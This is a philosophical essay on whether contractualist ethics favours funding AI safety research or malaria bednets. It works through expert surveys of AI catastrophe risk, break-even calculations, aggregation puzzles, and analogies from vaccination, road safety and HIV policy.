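### How likely is the catastrophe?

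Grace and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of its kind. In one of several versions of the question about extinction, they asked how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 per cent.

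Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent from an audience at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of the same question before the event. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most AI researchers, though AI had also advanced a good deal since the earlier survey.

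The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful here because it gives dates. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10 per cent of the people alive. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 5 per cent if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

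It is hard to know how much weight to give the second scenario. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the world of 2030. That is a guess about what colleagues will say, not a 23 per cent probability of the scenario, and the institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out. Someone who gave rapid progress a weight of about a quarter anyway, and treated everything else as slow, would arrive at a risk of roughly 2 per cent by 2050.

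The table adds three individual estimates, from the philosophers Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith and from Hubinger. Shulman and Thornley cite the first two in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | Median 1% |
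| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | By 2050 | Median 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | Before 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone dies | Next 10 years | Over 10% |

Most of these figures overstate what a contractualist can count as a risk of death to people now living. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without everyone dying, and the survivors would have serious claims, but not claims against being killed. A catastrophe on the institute's definition could kill only slightly more than one person in ten, so a 5 per cent chance of one could mean as little as a 0.5 per cent chance of death for each person. Many people alive today will also die of something else long before the end of the hundred years Ord considers.

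Individual guesses vary much more widely than the table suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. One reason may be that people know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. But information alone does not seem to settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise that brought sceptics and worried forecasters together. Their estimates had differed by about 20 percentage points, and the exercise narrowed the gap by about one point.

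Critics object to assigning numbers at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and implies that these estimates are not. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts one common scenario, an AI-designed plague, because making a working virus takes many delicate steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. This is a reason to lower the estimate for one route to extinction, but there may be other routes. Even the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

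A donor still has to use some estimate. The rest of this comparison starts from 10 per cent, which favours the AI research.

### What does a donation buy?

Estimates of *f* are rougher still. Shulman and Thornley project that a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their better guess is 0.5 points. They say they lack the space to defend the lower figure fully, and instead ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that all fit our evidence about this one. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. This makes the estimate easier to grasp but gives no independent reason to believe it.

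If we spread the benefit evenly over the $400 billion, each million dollars lowers the risk by between one in 400 million and one in 80 million. With five billion lives at stake, that saves about 12 to 60 people in expectation. The same money spent on nets would save 200, so a utilitarian who counted only present lives would buy the nets too.

The average may hide large differences, though. At most $10 billion of the total is for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley don't divide the benefit among the three dangers, but if a third of it came from that $10 billion, each of those billions would lower the risk by between one in 30,000 and one in 6,000.

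No experiment could check these figures, because nobody can compare a world that funded the research with one that did not. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews ways of deciding how cost-effective such work must be to deserve funding, and considers whether each is feasible. The economist Charles Jones thinks the danger could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending would be (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, 2025).

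The two factors are probably not independent either. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger told readers of his post that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems and are not clearly on track to find one. That is part of why his *p* is high, but it is also a reason to doubt that another million dollars of research would remove much of the risk. This reason is not conclusive, because early money may matter most in a field that has no plan, and a donor could also fund efforts to slow AI development. But someone who accepts the most alarming estimates of *p* should not automatically combine them with the most hopeful estimates of *f*.

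### Where is the break-even point?

Suppose that $1 billion lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in ten thousand. This is Fischer's basis point, and the cost lies within the range we just worked out for AI spending. If smaller sums have proportional effects, a $1 million donation lowers each person's risk by one in ten million. Across about 8.2 billion people, that saves about 820 lives in expectation, four times as many as the nets.

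The average net recipient gains one chance in 1,500, however, which is nearly 7,000 times as much as anyone gains from the research.

A higher probability of catastrophe doesn't close this gap by itself. If the initial risk is 10 per cent, $1 billion removes a thousandth of it. If catastrophe is instead certain and the same money still removes a thousandth of the risk, each person's gain from a million dollars rises tenfold, to one in a million, but the net recipient still gains about 670 times as much. Certain catastrophe would also make the nets less valuable, because a child saved from malaria would live for only ten more years, say, rather than fifty. If the research works, she gains the other forty years. Counting years of life reduces the gap to a factor of about 170, which is still large.

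A million dollars of AI research would have to lower everyone's risk by one in 1,500 to match the average net recipient's claim. The table shows what that requires at different levels of risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk that $1 million must remove | Cost of removing the whole risk at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 15 | $15 million |
| 10% | 1 in 150 | $150 million |
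| 50% | 1 in 750 | $750 million |
| 100% | 1 in 1,500 | $1.5 billion |

At the price assumed above, removing a 10 per cent risk would cost $1 trillion. For AI research to give each person as much as a net does, $150 million would have to be enough, and hardly anyone who works on the problem believes that it is.

A utilitarian will prefer the research if a million dollars lowers everyone's risk by more than one in 41 million, since that is enough to save more than 200 lives. So the dispute about aggregation affects the choice only when the reduction is between one in 41 million and one in 1,500. Both views favor the nets if the reduction is smaller than that and the research if it is larger. The range is wide because the research reaches about 27,000 times as many people as the nets.

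The size of the donation matters too. Spending ten times as much on nets protects ten times as many people but gives each of them the same one chance in 1,500, whereas spending ten times as much on research reduces everyone's risk by ten times as much. At the assumed price, a donor with $6.7 billion could therefore give each person on Earth as much as a net gives its average recipient. Whether a smaller donor may think of her donation as part of such a sum is a separate question.

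### What a relevance threshold changes

On a partially aggregative view, the claims for the research only have to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. If the threshold is again a tenth of that claim's strength, and the competitor is the average recipient of a net, the research must give each person at least a 1 in 15,000 chance of being saved. That takes $667 million at the assumed price. At that point all 8.2 billion claims become relevant, and the research is favored because it saves about 547,000 lives in expectation, compared with 133,000 for nets. So on this view a donor with $600 million should buy nets and a donor with $700 million should fund research, although the research saves about four times as many lives per dollar in both cases.

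The threshold also depends on who else needs help. If they are young children, each of whom gains a 1 in 250 chance of being saved by a net, the required donation rises to $4 billion. If a patient will certainly die without treatment, the donation would have to raise each person's chance of surviving an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points, which would mean eliminating a 10 per cent risk. If the risk is below 10 per cent, no amount of money could make the claims of the people it threatens relevant.

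Defenders of the research can avoid all this by adopting Francis's view, on which small risks of death always count against larger ones. The million-dollar donor should then fund the research, because it would save 820 lives in expectation and the alternative would save 200. Someone who prefers the sacrifice test will find it hard to agree. The research lowers each person's risk of death by one in ten million, roughly the risk of a single car trip, and a claim that small fails the test against a dying patient. It is less obvious that such a claim fails against someone who would receive a bed net, since she too is asking only for a reduction in risk. But if we compare the two reductions directly, hers is thousands of times larger.

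The ex post view weakens the case for the research, because the nets will almost certainly save somebody, whereas the deaths from AI would all occur together. The strongest claim to the nets is now about ten million times as strong as the strongest claim to the research, instead of 7,000 times. On this view, a high probability of catastrophe strengthens the case for funding the research only if the donor can change that probability by a large amount.

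### Could a fate worse than death make up the difference?

So far the comparison has included only one harm, death. Being tortured by a misaligned AI for decades or centuries would be worse, which could make up for a smaller probability.

By expected value, the person threatened with fifty years of torture in Fischer's earlier example has the stronger claim only if the torture would be more than a thousand times as bad as dying now. If death deprives a person of fifty good years, each year of torture must then be about a thousand times as bad as a good year is good. Some people would accept this about the worst torture. Rethink Priorities adds that contractualists who give extra weight to people with poor prospects will also favour the person who may be tortured, but this is true only if expected value already favours her. If the torture is less than a thousand times as bad as death, she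 has better prospects than the person who may die, other things equal, so the extra weight favours the person who may die.

Suppose that a million-dollar donation cuts everyone's risk of AI catastrophe by one in ten million, and that one such catastrophe in a hundred would lead to torture instead of a quick death. The donation then cuts each person's risk of torture by one in a billion. For that to give a person as strong a claim as someone who would receive a net, the torture would have to be about 670,000 times as bad as death. If each year of torture did as much harm as a thousand bad years, the torture would have to last more than 33,000 years. If every AI catastrophe led to torture, about 330 years would be enough.

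A donor could do better by funding work aimed specifically at preventing such outcomes, if it removed a larger share of that risk. Fischer and his co-author doubt that the risk is large enough to matter. The AI would have to be misaligned in a very particular way, have considerable power, and be able to cause suffering orders of magnitude worse than death. They also note that some futures full of suffering would contain no terrible lives. A universe with vast numbers of insects whose lives are each slightly bad would trouble a utilitarian, but a contractualist would see in it only many weak claims.

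In their last argument, they imagine the donor explaining to a child that he let her catch malaria because he wanted to make a marginal difference to the already tiny probability that some future people would suffer intensely. They think this sounds strained even if the expected benefit per person is higher. But part of the strain comes from the mention of future people. If the child herself might be tortured, the donor can tell her that he reduced a danger to her as well. And if the expected benefit to her is greater than that of a net, the ex ante view that Fischer and his co-author defend gives her no reason to complain. To keep their verdict in that case, they have to rely on their suggestion that contractualists may ignore very small probabilities.

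## Should we assess one donor's difference or everyone's combined effort?

The comparisons so far have measured what one donation does for each person. But under Scanlon's theory, the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and a principle applies to everyone in the same position. So it is unclear whether a donor has to justify her own gift or the general practice of funding AI safety when children need bednets.

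Rethink Priorities sets this question aside. Fischer and his co-author use four principles to decide whether to free Jones, then discuss only claims to help, which they think simplifies the argument without harming it. They are right about Jones, because one bystander can free him by cutting the power. But the ex ante view is often stated in a way that doesn't settle whether to assess one person's action or a shared policy. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes it as telling us to follow principles that permit the action satisfying the strongest claim, and then measures claims by what a policy gives each person. When thousands of donors each contribute a little, an action and a policy can get different verdicts.

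### What a bigger budget buys

Spending more on nets helps more people, while spending more on AI research increases the benefit to the same people. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, a 1 in 1,500 chance from each $3.33 spent on nets and a 1 in 10,000 chance from each $1 billion spent on research.

| Combined budget | People the nets would cover | Cut in each recipient's risk | Cut in everyone's risk from research |
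|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 300,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 billion | 300 million | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $6.7 billion | 2 billion | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| $10 billion | 3 billion | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The strongest claims for research and for nets are equal when about 6.7 billion (10,000/1,500 billion) is spent. Below that sum, the strongest claims are for nets, and above it they are for research.

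The break-even point is lower because net recipients are also at risk from AI. If donors fund research instead of nets, a recipient loses the net but gains some protection from catastrophe. At $3.3 billion, research cuts everyone's risk by one in 3,000. Compared with funding nets, funding research would then leave a recipient's overall risk one in 3,000 higher and everyone else's one in 3,000 lower. So if a person's claim is the difference in their risk between the two options, the claims are equal at about half the original sum.

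Both figures depend on constant returns. Suppose the first billion still buys one in 10,000, but donors must spend four times as much to double the benefit because they fund the most promising projects first. The two uses then break even at about $44 billion. If doubling the budget instead quadruples the benefit, perhaps because small research efforts achieve little, they break even at $2.6 billion. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

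Nets don't have constant returns either. Two billion people is a very large number to protect, and a commenter on the Rethink Priorities post points out that the Against Malaria Foundation can't use unlimited money. Once everyone who needs a net has one, further donations must go to something else. That could be a weaker use of money, or it could be treatment or cash for people who already have nets, which would give each of them more and raise the break-even point for research.

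No budget can remove more risk than exists, so pooling donations can strengthen the case for funding AI research over nets only if the risk from AI is above one in 1,500.

### Whose money counts?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines many wounded men lying thirsty in the desert and an equal number of altruists who each have a pint of water. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart that will distribute the water equally among the men. Each altruist would give each man only an extra drop or so, but together they would give every man a pint. Parfit concludes that even if an act makes no noticeable difference to anyone, someone may have a duty to do it because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

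We can adapt the case to the donors by supposing that each of a thousand altruists can either share a pint equally among a thousand men or give one man half a pint and spill the rest. An altruist who compares claims one pair at a time will give one man half a pint, since that matters far more to him than a thousandth of a pint matters to any other man. But if all the altruists reason this way and choose different men, every man gets half a pint instead of a whole one.

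Every wounded man can object to a principle that has this result, and he can do so entirely on his own behalf. Scanlon allows for such objections. In his 1998 book he says that when we assess a principle, we have to consider what would happen if people generally acted on it, as well as what one act would do. By the same reasoning, a net recipient could object to a principle telling donors to buy nets if they had $10 billion between them. Research would cut her risk by one in 1,000 rather than one in 1,500. (This counts every recipient at the average. A young child gains about one in 250 from a net, so she could not object on these grounds until the budget reached $40 billion.)

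This supports Otsuka's suggestion, reported by Francis, that a government could justify saving the greater expected number as a policy in everyone's interest. But this justification is limited when the benefits go to different people. With a small budget, switching from nets to research is bad for the people who would have received the nets, and they can object to it.

A donor's gift is harder to justify by appealing to a group if the group doesn't exist. If only three altruists turn up, pouring their water into the cart gives each man three-thousandths of a pint, and they should each hand over half a pint instead. A donor who gives $1 million to AI research when nobody else will give can't tell a child's parents that $6.7 billion would have protected the child just as well. The natural solution is a conditional principle, on which donors should join the common effort if enough other people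 are contributing and otherwise help the person with the strongest claim.

Even the conditional principle has an odd result. If returns are constant, the donor's million lowers each person's risk by one in ten million whether or not others give. Yet under the principle her duty changes when the total passes $6.7 billion, although her gift's effects on the child and on everyone else stay the same. She also can't take credit for what the others would have done without her. In Parfit's example, four people can raise a hundred trapped miners to the surface by standing on a platform. I could be the fourth, but a fifth person will take my place if I go and save ten other people by myself. If I counted a quarter of the hundred lives as my share, I would stay with the miners, and the ten would die even though the miners would have been saved without me.

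The two cases are consistent. The altruists should cooperate because every wounded man is then better off than if they all acted separately, whereas the fourth rescuer adds nothing by staying. A contractualist can recognise both facts without adding up claims. But the miners' case also shows that a group's success doesn't by itself justify each member's contribution. If returns to research fall as in the $44 billion example, the last million spent achieves only half as much as the average million, and someone who could have had a net may reasonably ask why the donor justifies the donation by the average.

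It is also unclear who belongs to the group, which could be private donors this year, everyone who has ever funded AI safety, or governments as well. Shulman and Thornley's proposed American programme would spend up to $10 billion on AI over ten years, so a government could pass the break-even point by itself. If its spending counts towards a private donor's total, the donor may fund research as soon as the programme exists, but otherwise must buy nets. Scanlon's test doesn't settle which boundary is right, because it can assess a principle for private donors or one for everyone with money to spend on saving lives. The broader principle seems preferable, since a person at risk has no reason to care whose money protects her, but it makes a donor's duties depend on spending the donor doesn't control.

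### Could contractualists coordinate?

Under the Rethink Priorities post, a commenter whom Fischer addresses as Eli suggests that if everyone followed contractualism, they might struggle to cooperate on problems where each individual makes little difference, such as climate change or preventing war between great powers. He notes that the two cases may differ, because every small cut in emissions plausibly helps, whereas war either breaks out or doesn't.

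Fischer replies that the question is whether people owe it to anyone to coordinate on climate change, given the alternatives, not whether they may do so. He compares those whom climate change might harm with starving children or people who have serious preventable diseases. If we have a good chance of helping the children or the sick, he finds it much more plausible that we don't owe it to anyone to put climate first.

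Eli finds this bizarre. He says that if everyone accepted it, nobody would work on climate change, because the scientists would take other jobs and give their earnings to the Against Malaria Foundation. The commenter who pointed out that the charity can't use unlimited money thinks Eli overstates the problem, since a tenth of the richest tenth of the world would soon pay for all the nets anyone needs. But the commenter thinks a revised objection succeeds, because contractualists would still have to spend almost unlimited sums on a single identifiable victim before working on large-scale problems.

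Fischer's reply ranks needs, which is enough for donors choosing where to send the next dollar. It doesn't address cases where everyone following the ranking would leave everyone worse off, including the people ranked highest. Starving children are also vulnerable to war and failed harvests. If enough people could protect them from these dangers by acting together, the children could reject the principle that each person should ignore the dangers because she can do little about them alone.

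Eli also describes a case he attributes to Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in the woods and a child cuts her foot on it twenty years later. No particular person was likely to step on it. Fischer answers that a contractualist can call leaving the glass callous or indecent, but cannot say that the future child's claim would take priority if burying the glass meant neglecting a present person's weighty interests. He adds that contractualists can therefore condemn leaving the glass in any realistic situation. That works for broken glass, which takes a few minutes to bury, but preventing a war or cutting emissions costs a great deal, and there is nearly always someone in serious need who could use the money.

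### The same choice many times over

A single person can also face this problem if she makes the same choice repeatedly. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that two judgments most people share are inconsistent. The first is that we may not cure many people's headaches rather than save someone's life. The second is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death for a small benefit to that same person, as when we drive a friend to the airport.

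Someone has swallowed poison, and we can give him one of two antidotes. The first will certainly save him but leave him with a headache. The second will cure the headache too, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, in which case he will die. If we may use the second antidote for him, we may presumably use it for every later victim. Over a long enough series, about one person in every billion will almost certainly die so that the rest can be free of headaches. Dougherty thinks that if it is wrong to bring about such a result, it is also wrong to make it almost certain. So we must give up either the judgment that we may use the second antidote or the judgment that it is wrong to let one person die to spare a billion others a headache, or both, though he doesn't say which.

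Dougherty thinks that when risks are independent, the number of times we take them doesn't affect whether we may take one of them. If you are wondering whether you left the gas on, it doesn't matter how often you have failed to go back and check before. So if taking a risk a billion times isn't worth the combined convenience, taking it once isn't worth it either. Parfit says something closer to the view that we may take a risk once or twice but not a billion times. He warns against ignoring a tiny chance if it affects very many people or we take it very many times, because the large numbers "roughly cancel out the smallness of the chance".

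This reasoning would help the single donor. If $10 billion of research is better for everyone than $10 billion of nets, and each million contributes equally, then Dougherty's principle suggests that each million should go to research. But his critics reject the step from one gift to the whole series. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that the argument confuses two claims, since it may be permissible to give each victim the risky antidote but not to give it to all of them. For example, two acts can each be harmless even though doing both would break a promise.

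Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses repeated risks to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. Wu gives a simplified version in *Aggregation and Reductio*. Suppose snapping your fingers would cure one headache but carry a tiny risk of killing someone else. On a partially aggregative view, you should snap. But it would be wrong to snap once if that cured an enormous number of headaches and was certain to kill one person. Now imagine walking down a corridor of buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives one person a ticket in a deadly lottery. Pressing any one button seems just like the first snap, but pressing them all amounts to the second.

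Wu shows that the problem doesn't need risk. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life, that 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and that a life outweighs any number of fingers. You make three choices on three days:

| Day | First option | Second option | Verdict of partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Save the arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Save the fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Save the life |

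By following the verdicts, you save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. By doing the opposite every day, you would have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers. Any plausible version of partial aggregation would have told you to save the larger total if you had faced a single choice between the two. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, describes the corresponding part of Horton's challenge, in which two losing groups combined can beat the two winning groups combined.

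A foundation with $10 billion is in the same position. If it awards 10,000 grants of $1 million and compares claims each time, every comparison favours nets by nearly 7,000 to one. If it makes a single grant, the comparison favours research, because research does more for everyone, including the three billion people who would have received nets. It seems absurd that the foundation's duty should depend on how many grants it divides the money into.

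Wu thinks a theory must assess a series of choices from one of two perspectives. On the Immediate Perspective, an agent considers only the effects of the choice in front of her. On the Planning Perspective, she chooses the series with the best overall result. Horton objects that the Immediate Perspective can require an agent to make a series of choices while forbidding her to skip straight to its outcome, which is the foundation's problem. He objects that on the Planning Perspective, what she should do today depends on whether she will live to make the later choices. The foundation would then have to fund nets if it expected to close after the first grant. Wu answers that each objection relies on the perspective the other attacks, so partial aggregationists should pick one perspective and accept its implications.

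That is a fair defence of partial aggregation as a consistent theory, but a donor still needs to know which perspective to pick. Wu tentatively suggests that the separateness of persons might require the Immediate Perspective when each choice affects different people, and allow planning when the choices affect the same person repeatedly. Each grant for nets protects different people, whereas every research grant protects the same 8.2 billion. On this suggestion, there is a good case for adding the research grants together. Someone who gains one chance in ten million from each of 10,000 grants ends up with one chance in 1,000, and we can add up her gains without combining them with anyone else's.

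### Frick's stage-by-stage test

Frick takes the opposite approach. According to Jakob, a commenter who is writing a paper on limited aggregation, Frick's "decomposition test" requires every act in a procedure to be justifiable when someone performs it. The test addresses a familiar worry about the ex ante view. Suppose we hold a lottery to choose one person to kill for everyone else's benefit. If the benefit is large enough and the chance of losing small enough, the procedure may be in everyone's interest beforehand. But once the lottery has picked someone, killing him is not in his interest. The procedure fails the test because this last act can't be justified when it is performed.

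Jakob objects that the test gives up what he finds most attractive about the ex ante view. Under the test, a first step can be in everyone's interest and still be unjustified because a later step would wrong somebody. The foundation would face the same problem. Its plan to spend $10 billion on research may be better for everyone than spending the money on nets. But if the test applies to giving, the directors have to justify each million as they pay it out, and each time the claim of someone who would otherwise get a net will defeat it. The foundation is then not allowed to carry out a plan that nobody would reject.

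The test's result also depends heavily on how many acts the procedure contains. Dougherty cites James Lenman's examples of lotteries followed by killings. In some of them a machine does the killing and nobody has to act after pressing the button, so there is no later human act for the test to rule out. Dougherty's own example is a giant roulette wheel that distributes antidotes to a billion people who have swallowed poison. You can load it with a billion vials that save lives but leave everyone with a headache, or with 999,999,999 vials that also cure the headache. If we assume that curing a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the second option is in everyone's interest beforehand, but someone is certain to die. Dougherty thinks this option is clearly wrong, and since it involves only one choice, dividing the procedure into stages doesn't help.

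## Would the same reasoning condemn vaccination, road safety and disaster planning?

Governments face real choices of the same kind as Dougherty's imaginary wheel. A vaccination campaign, a crash barrier or a flood wall lowers each person's risk slightly, and the money could often have saved somebody who is already ill. Some of these measures also kill a few people. If many tiny benefits can't outweigh one strong claim, most public protection looks wrong. Critics conclude that the argument against funding catastrophe prevention rules out too much.

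The pattern behind this objection is now known as the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described. A measure that does a lot for a population may do very little for any one member of it. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent chance of a fatal heart attack, and 100,000 others each have a 1 per cent chance. A drug that halves the risk would save about 50 people in the small group, where each person's risk falls by five percentage points, and about 500 in the large group, where each person's risk falls by half a point.

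Stephen John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) describes this as a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions about many such cases, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. He thinks it identifies considerations that any ethics of risk needs, even if it can't provide a complete one.

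Critics who say that anti-aggregative views would paralyse policy tend to run together three questions about a protective measure:

- May we impose the risks it carries?
- May we pay for it at all?
- May we pay for it when the money could rescue someone instead?

### Imposing a risk

Frick's main example, which Rüger recounts in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, is a choice between vaccines for a million children who will otherwise be killed by a virus. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to life with one paralysed leg, and 0 to death.

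| Vaccine | Result | Expected value for each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, but the virus paralyses one leg | 8 |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1 per cent chance that the vaccine does nothing, and is otherwise healthy | 9.99 |
| 3 | The vaccine does nothing for 1,000 known children, and the rest are healthy | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the rest |

If we choose Vaccine 2, we expect about 1,000 children to die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. On a non-aggregative ex post view, that child's claim is stronger than any child's claim to keep the use of a leg, so we must choose Vaccine 1. Yet anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose Vaccine 2 for her. Frick divides the decision into a million decisions about one child each, and Vaccine 2 is better in every one. We can then tell every child, including those who die, that we did what was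 best for her given what we knew. We couldn't say that to the 1,000 children for whom Vaccine 3 would certainly not work.

But the ex post view doesn't have to forbid Vaccine 2. Compared with Vaccine 1, a child who dies loses 8 and a child who survives gains 2. That gain is a quarter of the loss, which is above the illustrative threshold of a tenth, so a partially aggregative view counts the survivors' claims. Their gains total nearly two million, against losses of about 8,000 for the children who die.

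Partial aggregation doesn't help the ex post view when the benefit is trivial. An airline may send planes over a remote island because the islander runs so little risk, but over enough routes and years, planes will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground. The ex post view would hardly discount that person's claim, and a shorter journey is too minor to weigh against a death. Curran cites Elizabeth Ashford and Barbara Fried among the philosophers who have found the ex post view too sensitive to risk and too constraining.

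Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes the charge more general. She thinks that many of the principles contractualists propose are aggregation under another name, and that the rest work only for "a handful of oddball cases at the margins of social life" and would "rule out all action" if we applied them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk. Aaron James and others have defended contractualism against such charges.

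The ex ante view doesn't rule out air travel, since most people gain more from it than they lose by living under the planes. The risk is harder to justify to someone who lives near an airport and never flies. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* extends Frick's discussion from one-off decisions to routine activities. For these, we can't divide the choice into equal gambles as Frick does with the vaccines, and compensating the people who come off worse is a natural remedy.

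The ex ante view may also permit too much. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will save her. If nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. It is then in each hostage's interest beforehand to let one of them die to spare the rest from scars. Rüger thinks contractualism was meant to rule out this kind of result.

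Frick can't easily distinguish the boxes from the vaccines, because he would allow a vaccine that was bound to fail certain children if finding out who they were would cost too much. Steuwer's version of the ex ante view distinguishes the two cases better, because the person in the weak box is already doomed and so has a full-strength claim.

### Paying for protection

Suppose a million drivers each pay $10 in tax for crash barriers that lower each driver's risk of death by one in 100,000. The barriers cost $10 million and save ten lives in expectation. If the reduction is worth more than $10 to each driver, which is a question for cost-benefit analysis, no driver has a reason to reject the policy, and nobody has to add up different people's claims to justify it. Anti-aggregationists therefore don't object to small benefits in general. They disregard them only when someone else has a much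 stronger claim to the same money.

The ex post view can require protection that nobody wants for herself. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, imagines a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, so on the ex ante view we shouldn't give out the pills. On the ex post view we should, because the claim of the person who would otherwise die is stronger than anyone's claim to avoid nausea. Curran notes that John calls this an absolute prevention paradox, since the treatment is in no one's interest beforehand but in someone's interest afterwards.

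### Protection or rescue

The conflict with ordinary policy appears when the $10 million could instead cure a driver who has just fallen ill. Her claim is about 100,000 times as strong as any other driver's. But suppose the disease strikes one driver in a million at random. Before anyone fell ill, a fund for treating it would have given each driver a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, and the barriers gave each driver ten times that chance. The government can tell the patient that the barriers gave her the better chance too. Some contractualists will accept this justification. Frick's stage-by-stage test rules it out, because the government must also be able to justify refusing to treat her once she is ill.

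Even without that test, the reply works only if the patient once stood to gain from the policy. If she was born with the disease, doesn't drive, or lives in another country, choosing barriers never improved her prospects. Funding AI safety research instead of bednets is closer to this case. The child who misses out on a net does gain some protection from AI, but unless donors spend billions, she gains far less than she loses.

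Frick compares protection with rescue in a case about a mine. We can either rescue one trapped miner or make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1. The safety work saves two lives in expectation, but the trapped miner's claim is about fifty times as strong as any future worker's, so Frick would rescue him. He thinks the ex post view favours the safety work. Rüger disagrees, because the safety work has only about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two workers, and an ex post theorist should take that into account.

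With 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save twenty lives in expectation. Frick admits that the ex ante view goes too far if it still requires us to rescue the one miner. He appeals here to reasons of wellbeing, and accepts that doing so scales back the ambitions of contractualism.

Governments and donors have faced the same choice over HIV. In a 2005 *Forbes* article recalled by the Center for Global Development, the economist Emily Oster argued that paying for AIDS drugs in Africa was humane but not economical, because the same money would save more lives if spent on prevention. Cost estimates gave her some support. According to *HIV prevention cost-effectiveness*, a systematic review, most of the prevention measures studied in Africa cost less than $100 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. *Cost-Effectiveness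 of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention* reports one estimate for drug treatment of 547 to 5,175 international dollars per DALY averted.

If we ignore differences in currency and year, prevention achieved between five and fifty times as much as treatment for the same money. The gap wasn't always so wide. A South African study found that treating patients who already had AIDS saved money by keeping them out of hospital. The Center for Global Development points out that Oster took the budget and the prices as fixed.

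The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that all lives have equal worth, so there is no moral basis for putting identified lives ahead of statistical ones. Frick examines their argument critically in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. On the ex ante view, he can answer that a patient who will die without drugs has a much stronger claim than someone whose chance of infection would fall by a few percentage points. He can accept that all lives have equal worth, because the claims differ in how much each person stands to gain. But if prevention really saves fifty times as much life, the case is a larger version of the mine with 1,000 workers, and by Frick's own standard the patient's stronger claim may not be enough.

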